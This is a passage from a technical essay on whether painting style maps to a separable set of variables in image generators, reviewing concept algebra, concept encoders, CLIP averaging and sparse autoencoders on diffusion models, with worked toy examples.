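Changing the style changes only the first term. To find the directions in which it can change, Wang and colleagues use prompts that differ only in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style". Subtracting one score from another cancels the last two terms. The differences span the style subspace, and if P is the projection onto it, the edit is

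s_edit = (I − P) s_original + P s_new.

The edited score keeps the original prompt's values outside the style subspace and takes the new prompt's values inside it.

The edit is exact for any new subject only if the style and subject subspaces are orthogonal. Suppose that at some y the score has two entries and style affects only the first, so P keeps the first entry. A photographic style contributes (3, 0) and a mathematician contributes (1, 2), so the original score is (4, 2), ignoring s_0. The new prompt is "Fauvism style", which tends to produce a landscape. Fauvism contributes (−2, 0) and the landscape (2, 1), so the new prompt's score is (0, 1). The edited score takes its first entry from the new prompt and its second from the original, which gives (0, 2), but the score for a Fauvist mathematician should be (−1, 2). The first entry is wrong because the subject also affects it, which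 causal separability does not rule out.

The error also disappears if the new prompt names the mathematician, as in one of Wang and colleagues' demonstrations. But then, if the theory held exactly, the edited score would equal the new prompt's own score, and editing would have no advantage over prompting. Any advantage must come from how the model handles unusual prompts.

Wang and colleagues did find a direction for style in their experiments. They combined seven styles with seven subjects that rarely occur in those styles, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque painting. Ten people compared pictures from three methods for each of the 49 pairs, on both style and content. They preferred concept algebra in 48% of cases, direct prompting in 16%, and a method that adds scores without projecting them in another 16%. In the remaining 20% they judged all three bad. Concept algebra may have kept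 the subject partly because the schedule used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the denoising steps.

The theory also implies that a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so the 28 styles that Wang and colleagues used to find the style subspace need at most 27. The bound is much lower if style consists of separate parts that affect the picture independently. For example, four palettes, five kinds of stroke and three textures make 60 styles but need at most 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 dimensions.

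Wang and colleagues show that a direction for sex computed from one species can fail on another. They computed the direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and used it to edit a portrait of a nurse, but the nurse's sex did not change as intended. The visible signs of sex depend on the species, because antlers distinguish a buck from a doe but not a man from a woman. Directions for some painting styles probably fail in the same way. A uniform grain might look much the same on any subject, but Cubism breaks up a violin differently from a face.

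The style subspace also depends on y, and the method recomputes it at each step, so even when the edit works, the method has not found one fixed direction for style.

Wang and colleagues did use a subset of coordinates for another task, placing a particular toy in front of the Eiffel Tower without the carpet from its photographs. They compared the scores for "a toy" and "a soccer ball" and selected the entries where the two differed by more than a threshold. This works because an object occupies part of the canvas. For a style, which usually covers the whole canvas, the same test would probably select most of the entries.

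### Encoders with a slot for each concept

Another approach is to give each concept its own variables. In *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate encoder for each named concept, such as category, colour or style. Each encoder turns a picture's CLIP features into an embedding that replaces a word in a prompt like "a photo of … with color …". The encoders are trained so that an existing image generator, which is left unchanged, can reproduce the picture from that prompt.

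Training the encoders to reproduce the picture doesn't ensure that each one captures only its own attribute. In one case, the category embedding for red berries also encoded their colour, so combining it with an embedding for orange did not work. Lee, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, "what is the color of the object?" and pulled the colour embedding toward the embedding of its answer. They gave this pull a small weight because a large one would move every shade of red to the embedding of the word "red".

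Twenty people ranked edits by realism and by how well they followed the instruction, and the rankings became scores from 0 to 1:

| Method | Editing category | Editing colour |
|---|---|---|
| Null-text Inversion | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Prompt with BLIP-2's description | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Concept encoders | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Removing the pull toward the answers lowered the CLIP-based score for how well edited pictures matched their descriptions, from 0.308 to 0.268 for category and from 0.302 to 0.263 for colour. Lee, Zhang and colleagues show examples for painting style but give no comparable scores. In one example, the encoders learned the unfamiliar style of a painting of a dog after 600 more training steps on it, and could then apply that style to other subjects.

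The style embedding is a subset of the variables in this new code because the experimenters designed it that way. The generator still passes the whole prompt through its text encoder, which mixes information between words, so style may not stay separate inside the generator. The training set was also small and simple, with an average of 669 generated pictures per domain and only two or three concepts in each. *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning* (2025), which aims to extend the approach to real-world images, likewise starts from the premise that reconstruction alone does not guarantee separate concepts.

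### Subtracting the average

If an embedding is the sum of a style part and a content part, we can separate the two without learning new variables. In *SCAdapter*, Trinh, Doi and Osanai (2025) average CLIP embeddings of the same content in many styles, so that the styles roughly cancel out and leave the content. Subtracting this average from the embedding of one picture should leave that picture's style.

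Suppose that a harbour has the content vector (4, 1) and an orchard (0, 5). The style vectors are (1, 2) for Impressionism, (−2, 1) for Cubism and (1, −3) for woodcut, which add up to zero. Each embedding is the sum of a content vector and a style vector:

| Subject | Impressionist | Cubist | Woodcut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | (5, 3) | (2, 2) | (5, −2) | (4, 1) |
| Orchard | (1, 7) | (−2, 6) | (1, 2) | (0, 5) |

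Subtracting the average from the Impressionist picture gives (1, 2) for both subjects, so no content remains. This does not require content and style to be orthogonal.

The effects of subject and style did have to add up. Suppose Cubism has an extra effect on harbours because it breaks up the masts, which moves the Cubist harbour from (2, 2) to (5, 2). The average for the harbour becomes (5, 1), so the style vector of the Impressionist harbour becomes (0, 2), while that of the Impressionist orchard is still (1, 2). The Impressionist style vector now depends on the subject, although the interaction affected only the Cubist picture.

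A missing style also causes an error. In the original example, if the collection has no woodcut of the harbour, the average of the harbour pictures is (3.5, 2.5), and the Impressionist style becomes (1.5, 0.5). Trinh and colleagues avoid such gaps by generating the pictures. They used existing style transfer methods to render 5,000 photographs and 5,000 paintings in 15 styles.

A new picture comes in only one style, so there is nothing to average. Trinh and colleagues instead train a network C to estimate the content vector from a single picture I, and define the style as S(I) = CLIP(I) − C(I). Any error in C's estimate also becomes an error in the style. If C returns (3, 1) for the Impressionist harbour instead of (4, 1), the style becomes (2, 2) instead of (1, 2), because it includes a quarter of the harbour's first content entry. Adding the content and style vectors gives back the exact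 embedding even when the separation is bad.

Two choices in the training data also affect what counts as style. The 15 styles include winter, autumn and dusk as well as Cubism and Impressionism, and the finished system can add snowflakes to a photograph. Trinh and colleagues remove colour before extracting content because they regard it as part of style, so the colour of an orange would largely count as style.

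They tested the style vectors on 900 pictures in 12 style categories. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart, was 0.171, compared with 0.168 for an earlier method, Style Tokenizer. The gain was tiny, and the low score means the groups overlapped considerably. The test didn't measure how much content remained in the vectors.

*TRACE* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of sum to CLIP embeddings, then removes leftover content from the style vectors by deleting the main directions in which content varies. In the example, content varies along (4, −4), the difference between the harbour and the orchard. Deleting that direction (and ignoring a rescaling step) changes the three style vectors to (1.5, 1.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −1). They no longer contain content, but they now lie on a single line, and Cubism and woodcut differ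 only in strength. With hundreds of dimensions the loss would usually be smaller, but any aspect of style that shares a direction with content is still deleted. Because the method makes the resulting subspaces orthogonal, their orthogonality is not a finding about CLIP.

Le and colleagues report that the full system reduced the leakage of content from style pictures by 29.5% compared with other stylisation methods. The system also changes how the generator uses the style, so subtraction may account for only part of the improvement.

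*AIComposer* (2025) goes further and claims that a linear operation easily separates style and content in CLIP features, but the evidence is mixed. When Ma and colleagues moved gradually from Cubism to drip painting in CLIP's space, the style changed in noticeable jumps. It changed more smoothly in the space of their trained model.

*Less is More* (2025) uses coordinates instead of directions. It zeroes the elements of a style picture's features that correspond to the unwanted content, and reports that this prevents content leakage. But the choice of elements depends on the content to be removed, so the remaining ones are not a fixed set of style variables.

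### When a model learns to separate concepts

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied when concepts become separate during training. They trained small diffusion models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, which was not in the training set. Each model received the colour and size as numbers, so it had far more information than one trained on unlabelled pictures.

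How quickly the model learned a concept depended on the concept signal, |∂G/∂z_i|, which measures how much the picture changes when concept i changes. Here G is the process that turns concepts into pictures. The model learned colour sooner when the contrast between red and blue was increased, and size sooner when the difference between large and small was increased. Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something like one of the familiar classes, with only the concept with the stronger signal correct. Later the model's output turned fairly suddenly toward the right combination.

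Around that turn, the model could already draw small blue circles, but ordinary prompts often failed to produce them. Park, Okawa and colleagues tried adding or subtracting the components for particular concepts in the model's internal activations. They also tried exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others failed throughout.

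They then put the prompt-processing part of the fully trained model into versions from earlier in its training. With this change, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. Later training therefore seems mainly to connect the prompt to an ability the model already has.

The gap can last much longer on real photographs. In a test on celebrity photos, the training data contained no women with hats. After two million training steps, the model still did not generate them when prompted, but changing its internal activations made it do so.

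Park, Okawa and colleagues found that incomplete captions made it harder for a model to separate colour from shape. They hid the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles. As they hid it more often, the prompt "blue triangle" produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. Captions of paintings often name the subject and leave out the style. If most captions for Impressionist harbours contained only the word "harbour", a model might similarly learn Impressionism as part of what a harbour looks like.

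The study tested much simpler concepts than painting style. Still, fine brushwork probably has a weak concept signal, so a model should learn it late, as a β-VAE should. The results also mean that a failed prompt for a Cubist harbour is poor evidence that the model cannot separate Cubism from harbours. Wang and colleagues' success with pairs that direct prompts handled badly may be another case of a model having an ability that direct prompts fail to bring out.

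### One rotation for every concept

Style is easier to match to a subset of the variables if we allow directions instead of only the original coordinates, because a rotation can turn any one subspace into a subset of the coordinates. But the same rotation must also work for the other concepts, or changing the remaining coordinates will change the style too.

Suppose style lies along (1, 0) and warm light along (0.71, 0.71). No rotation of perpendicular axes can line them up with both directions, which are 45 degrees apart. Axes that aren't perpendicular could give each feature its own coordinate, but the style coordinate would then depend on the direction chosen for light. With three features in two dimensions, even these axes can't give each feature its own coordinate.

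A single rotation can give every concept its own coordinates only if the concepts' subspaces are orthogonal and fit into the code together. A code of 512 numbers has room for at most 51 concepts of ten dimensions each. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that under standard training, a model needs this structure to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. They found it only partly in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of vision models, and models with more of it generalised better. These findings concern recognition, so they don't show that a generator has the same structure.

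The clearest positive example in a generator is colour in Flux, which compresses a picture into a grid with 16 numbers at each position. *StyleComposer* (Lee, Kang and Ahn, 2026) encoded 512 pictures of plain colours and found that three directions explained 97% of the variation between them. When the hue, saturation or brightness of five ordinary scenes was changed, 93% of the resulting change lay in those three dimensions, compared with the 19% expected if the change were spread equally across all directions. After a rotation, colour therefore corresponds almost entirely to three of the 16 coordinates. The method edits those three and leaves the other 13 unchanged at the generation step where the edit is made, although later steps can still respond to the new colours.

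They did not find a similar subspace for brushwork. To see how the model copies texture from another picture, they added that picture's attention keys and values to those of the picture being generated. This transferred colour, texture, layout and objects. When they shuffled the keys so that they no longer matched their values, most of the colour still transferred but very little of the texture did. Texture in this model therefore seems to depend on how keys and values are paired across the picture, and rotating the axes of either would not turn that pairing into a few style coordinates.

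## Do sparse autoencoders find variables for style?

Even when a network stores features in superposition, a longer code could give every feature its own coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a code, without labels, for another network's internal activations. It describes each activation using only a few features from a large dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

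An SAE takes a list of numbers h from inside a trained network, such as the 1,280 numbers that one block of an image generator computes for one position in its grid. It then works in three steps:

1. The *encoder* multiplies h by a learned matrix, which gives one reading for each feature in the dictionary. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in h.
2. The *top-k rule* keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero. Any negative readings also become zero.
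3. The *decoder* stores a feature vector for each feature, with as many entries as h. It multiplies each feature vector by its reading and adds up the results.

In symbols,

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + a)) and h′ = W_dec s + b,

where a and b are learned offsets and the columns of W_dec are the feature vectors. Training mainly adjusts these numbers to make the reconstruction h′ as close as possible to h.

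We can try this on the toy code in which gold leaf, Pointillist dots and woodcut lines share two dimensions. Suppose an SAE has learned their three directions, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has k = 2 and no offsets:

| Features present | Activation | Readings (gold, dots, lines) | SAE code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold leaf | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
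| Gold leaf and dots | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |

The reconstruction is exact for gold leaf alone. With two features present, the SAE identifies both, but the reconstruction is half the correct length. A real SAE has far more dimensions, so its features interfere less, though some error remains.

The dots have their own coordinate in the SAE code but not in the two original numbers. Style might therefore correspond to a subset of an SAE's features even if it corresponds to no subset of the network's own numbers. This would be a real finding because the SAE is trained without labels. The impossibility theorem shows that some inductive bias is still necessary, and SAE training favors describing each activation with few features. This bias helps only if the features people care about also give the sparsest description.

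### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL that needs one to four denoising steps. They chose the four blocks that most affected the picture from the eleven that receive information from the prompt. They ran the model on 1.5 million prompts and recorded what each block added to its input at each position of a 16 × 16 grid, which gave 384 million lists of 1,280 numbers per block. Each block has its own dictionary of 5,120 features, and the best version had k = 160. A block's dictionary applies to every position, so researchers can map where in the picture a feature is active.

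To test whether the features control the picture, Surkov and colleagues moved them from one picture to another:

1. They generated a source picture and a target picture from the same random noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny".
2. A segmentation model marked the relevant region in each picture.
3. For each feature, they calculated its share of all SAE activity in the source region and subtracted its share in the target region. A feature with 6% of the activity in the source and 1% in the target would score 0.05.
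4. They generated the target picture again. For most kinds of edit, they added the highest-scoring features during generation and subtracted the lowest-scoring ones.

They did this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs of pictures for each (47 for style). A good edit had to bring the picture closer to the source prompt, as measured by CLIP, without moving it far from the original target picture. They measured the distance from the original with LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for two pictures.

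For a given amount of change to the picture, edits made with SAE features matched the source prompt better than edits made with the blocks' neurons (51,200 per block) or with steering, which copies the block's whole contribution for the region. This held for every kind of edit except deleting an object. Attempts to delete an object often just moved it elsewhere.

Plain steering was also highly effective. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more SAE features, the result approached that of steering, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, because all the features together approximate the block's whole contribution. Transferring part of the contribution worked better than transferring all of it, which is more relevant to the claim that style corresponds to a subset of the variables.

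### The features of the style block

Most of the features selected for style edits came from a block called up.0.1, which also supplied the most features for changes of colour, material and background. Judging by its position in the network, it is the same as Frenkel and colleagues' block 5, which most affected colour. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement strengthens the case that this part of SDXL affects appearance more than subject.

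The individual features in up.0.1 seem to correspond to ingredients of style rather than whole styles. For a prompt about a sloth at a barbecue, the most active ones affected light, shadow, animal hair and the glow of lamps in the background. Some had opposite effects when strengthened and weakened, such as making part of the picture more orange or more blue. When Surkov and colleagues turned on a single feature everywhere and left the prompt empty, the result usually looked like a texture. These pictures had a slightly higher CLIP similarity to the word "texture" than photographs of real textures did (0.20 compared with 0.18).

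Some of these features probably count as content. One adds a tiger's stripes, and the researchers used it to give a pirate a striped face. Stripes are a surface pattern, but they are also part of what makes an animal a tiger.

The features also act locally. Strengthening or weakening an up.0.1 feature changed the picture roughly three to five times as much where the feature was active as where it was not. A change of painting style would usually require turning features on everywhere, but Surkov and colleagues found that this did not work well with these features in existing pictures.

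The transfer test is less informative about style than about objects. A successful change from Impressionism to Cubism should alter almost every part of the picture, so LPIPS will be high even if the subject stays the same. The test also kept the transferred features at their original positions in the source picture, so they carried information about layout as well as appearance.

The test also selected features separately for each pair of pictures, whereas the subset claim requires one fixed set S. Many of the selected features came from the block up.0.1, but the counts by block don't show whether the same features recurred across pairs.

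### Does style have the same variables throughout generation?

In a model with many denoising steps, a feature that controls style at one step may not control it at another. To study this, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each again with 5,120 features.

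They labelled the features automatically. Other models found and outlined the objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and a feature received an object's name if it was active in roughly the same area. To edit style, they picked features from the middle dictionary that stood for cartoons, for paintings, and for sea and sand. They then added the chosen feature's vector f_c to the block's contribution Δ at every position (i, j):

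Δ̃_ij = Δ_ij + β_ij f_c, with β_ij = β ‖Z_ij‖ / Σ ‖Z_ij‖.

Here Z_ij is the SAE code at that position, and β sets the overall strength. The edit therefore has the same direction at every position but is stronger where the SAE code is larger.

A separate test of layout tried to confine an object, such as a dog or a book, to one quarter of the picture. The results for both tests were:

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits counted as successful | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Overall change (LPIPS) |
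|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Only the early edits clearly controlled layout, since an object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time by chance. Early style edits changed the composition without producing the intended style. Middle-stage edits changed the style while leaving objects roughly in place. Late edits affected only fine texture, which may be partly because the late stage was half as long as the others.

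The success rates for style look better than they are. Tinaz and colleagues counted an edit as successful if it increased the CLIP similarity to the target at all, so random changes might succeed about half the time. The target was an average of the object names attached to the feature, so the measure does not distinguish style from subject. In the middle stage, the largest rise in similarity (0.028) was for sea and sand, which are subjects rather than styles. The painting feature, which is closest to painting style, had a rise of 0.015 and a success rate of 88%.

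Each stage has its own dictionary, so the style variables found at one stage are not automatically the style variables at another. The painting feature is number 2929 in the early dictionary, 2137 in the middle one and 3593 in the late one. Tinaz and colleagues matched these features by the similarity of their object labels, so the early edits may have failed partly because the matched feature represented something else.

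But separate dictionaries may not be necessary. Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on SDXL Turbo's one-step process and found that the SAEs also explained most of the variation in its four-step process and in the 20 steps of ordinary SDXL. After the first few steps, the active features changed little from one step to the next. Park, Ko and colleagues similarly found that mostly the same attention heads respond to style throughout generation.

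The two sets of results are compatible if the features stay the same but their effects change during generation. Early on, the layout is not yet fixed, so a push toward "painting" can move objects. Later, the same push can change only their appearance. A fixed set of style variables could therefore exist, but changing them would leave the layout intact only at certain steps. In the formal statement, we would have to specify both which coordinates S contains and when z_S changes.

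### Attaching names to features

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the features of one block, but found its descriptions unsatisfactory for the other blocks, including up.0.1. Two methods from 2026 use labels to deal with this.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, first train an ordinary SAE on a diffusion model's middle layer, with a penalty on large readings instead of the top-k rule. The dictionary has 65,536 features. They then freeze the SAE and learn a linear map for each named concept, such as smiling, which turns the SAE code s into a change to the layer's activation:

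Δh = W s + c.

Training adjusts W and c to bring the edited picture closer to the concept, as measured by CLIP, while changing the picture as little as possible. CASL associates the concept with the features that have the largest weights in W. The main experiments use only the top feature.

CASL uses labels to select features that the SAE found without them, but the labels also determine the direction of the edit. Changing a selected feature adds a multiple of its column in W rather than its original feature vector. A successful edit therefore shows that the feature can be used to control a direction learned from CLIP, but not that the model itself uses the feature to produce smiles.

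He and colleagues measure precision by dividing the average change in the target attribute's classifier score by the average change in the scores for all other attributes. For smiling, CASL's ratio was 4.5, meaning the smiling score changed 4.5 times as much as the other scores did on average. The best of the five other methods had a ratio of 3.4. The test used only 32 pictures, though, and the results varied widely from picture to picture.

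The ranking of the methods also depends on the classifier. CASL had the highest ratio for all five facial attributes when the classifier was ResNet18, but only for "big nose" when it was ViT-B/16. He et al. advise against comparing ratios from different classifiers.

They tested faces, churches and dogs, but not painting style. One concept for churches was "Gothic", which is a style of architecture, so in a picture of a church it belongs to the content. The researchers could not calculate its precision ratio because the church pictures had no attribute labels.

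### Reserving variables for each concept

The second method assigns variables to concepts in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 1,500 prompts using a fixed list of concepts, including hair colours, poses, objects and places, and reserved ten variables for each concept. If a prompt contains a concept, that concept's ten variables take learned values, which are the same in every prompt that contains it. Otherwise they are all zero. A decoder learns to reconstruct each prompt's embedding from these variables. The embedding is a list of about 1.3 million numbers.

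El Harzli and colleagues changed brown hair to blond by setting the brown-hair variables to zero, giving the blond-hair variables their learned values, and passing the new embedding to Stable Diffusion 3.5. They tested this in settings where the training prompts contained no character with both blond hair and blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 pictures, and the hair colour was correct in all of them. They acknowledge that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too, and that hair colour may be an easy case.

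The method imposes the division into groups rather than discovering it. It reserves ten variables for each concept on the list, and would do the same if someone split the prompts in half at random and labelled the halves A and B. It also cannot discover concepts missing from the list.

The ten variables could also be replaced by a single variable that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Their values are the same in every prompt, so the decoder always adds the same vector for a given concept. Training therefore amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on the list of concepts in each prompt. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that more variables per concept might separate the concepts more finely, but in this version the extra variables would not let the code represent anything new. The researchers also describe a version with an encoder, in which the values could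 vary between prompts, but did not train it.

The method can test whether the effects of concepts add together. If the embedding for a blond sailor is roughly a blond vector plus a sailor vector, swapping vectors will work for combinations that were not in the training prompts. The success with hair colour suggests that this is at least approximately true for hair. An experimenter could easily add "Cubist" and "Impressionist" to the list and test new pairings of style and subject. Success would show that style and subject add together in the prompt embedding, but not that they stay separate in the network that produces the picture, because the method edits the embedding before it reaches that network.

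### Which dictionary is the right one?

An unsupervised SAE is trained without predefined concepts, but its features still depend on the size of its dictionary and how many features can be active at once. The four harbour and orchard pictures show why the number of active features matters. In the original code, every picture has two non-zero coordinates, one for content and one for style. In the rotated code, each has only one, so the rotated code is sparser even though it mixes content with style.

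The same thing can happen with a dictionary of four features. One dictionary has features for "harbour", "orchard", "Impressionist" and "Cubist", and uses two for each picture. Another has a feature for each of the four pictures and uses only one at a time. Both reconstruct the pictures exactly, so a preference for sparsity favours the second, which has no feature for style.

Separate features for subject and style have an advantage when there are many combinations and the dictionary is small. With 50 subjects and 20 styles, 70 features can describe all 1,000 combinations, two at a time. But a dictionary with 1,000 features could have one for each combination. As a dictionary grows, a general feature for Cubism may therefore split into features for Cubist harbours, Cubist portraits and so on. Splitting can still help under the top-k rule, because describing a picture's subject and style with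 one feature leaves another available for some other detail.

El Harzli and colleagues raise such problems, citing Chanin and colleagues for the finding that SAEs can split one concept across several features or combine several concepts in one. They also cite *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask and colleagues (2025), as evidence that large SAEs are unstable and that their features have no standard correspondence to concepts. Surkov and colleagues are more optimistic, citing preliminary evidence that different training runs find largely the same features. That evidence comes from a very small language model, whereas the warning about instability concerns large SAEs. For image generators, Surkov and colleagues compared dictionaries of several sizes and found that larger ones explained more of the variance, but they did not use this comparison to test whether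 the same features reappeared.

Tinaz and colleagues also observed some less meaningful features in Stable Diffusion. Several features often responded to the same region, such as the food in a bowl, perhaps because one represented food and another roundness. Other features were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these result from the top-k rule, since the SAE may fill its k places with arbitrary features when there are too few meaningful ones.

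The subset claim does not require a single feature for Cubism. If the style is split across many features, the set S could contain all of them, including those for Cubist harbours, Cubist portraits and other Cubist subjects. The style would then be readable, because any active feature in S would indicate Cubism. But S would not be restrictive, because turning on the feature for Cubist portraits would also add a face.

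Another reply is that two dictionaries can contain different features and still cover the same directions. If one SAE has features for warm light and rough strokes, and another has features for two mixtures of them, both can describe the same changes in style. The instability would then matter less for editing, but this would support the claim that style is a subspace rather than that it corresponds to particular coordinates.

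### What the dictionary leaves out

Every SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained. At the layer and stage where Tinaz and colleagues' style edits worked best, their SAEs explained 51% to 57% of the variance, depending on k, which leaves almost half of it outside the dictionary's features.

To preserve the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain, Surkov et al. and Tinaz et al. edit images by adding feature vectors to the original activation instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. But the unexplained part may contain information about style. If it does, the style can change while all the SAE's style features stay fixed, and consistency fails.

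Some evidence suggests that the missing information matters for art. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings that image-recognition networks produce for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared classifiers that used the SAE features with classifiers that used the original embeddings. For the network DINOv2, the SAE features slightly improved accuracy on photographs (from 83.2% to 83.8%) and on pencil sketches (from 62.2% to 63.4%). On artistic renditions, including paintings, cartoons and sculptures, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. Accuracy on these works also fell for the other two networks they tested, by two and four percentage points.

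The task was to recognise objects, so these figures do not measure how much information about style the SAEs lost. They do suggest that a dictionary learned from photographs can describe art poorly. El Harzli and colleagues point out that training an SAE to minimise reconstruction error may favour frequent patterns over rare ones. A style that is rare in the training pictures may then have no feature, even if the generator can paint in it.

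### Testing both conditions together

Neither study of style edits tests whether one set of features both determines the style and leaves the content alone.

He and colleagues come closest, but with faces. Besides measuring the side effects of their edits, they tested how well a linear classifier could recognise an attribute from the features that CASL associates with it. Guessing would be right half the time:

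| Attribute | Accuracy with 1 feature | With 4 features | With 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Big nose | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Young | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| No beard | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Blond hair | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The classifier recognised the attribute better when it used more features, but the precision ratio of the edits was highest when He and colleagues changed only one feature, and it fell as they changed more. The single feature that made the cleanest edit was a poor guide to whether a person was smiling, and the 16 features that almost determined this had more side effects when changed together. For these attributes, no set of features they tried was best for both readability and restrictiveness.

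Painting style might show the same conflict more strongly, since it combines more properties than a smile does. To test this, an experimenter could choose a set of SAE features in advance and copy their values from a Cubist painting of an orchard into an Impressionist painting of a harbour. The experimenter could then use a style descriptor, such as Somepalli and colleagues', to check whether the result was Cubist, and an object classifier to check whether it still showed a harbour. The reverse test would keep the harbour's values for those features and copy everything else from the orchard, including the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct. The result should be an Impressionist orchard.
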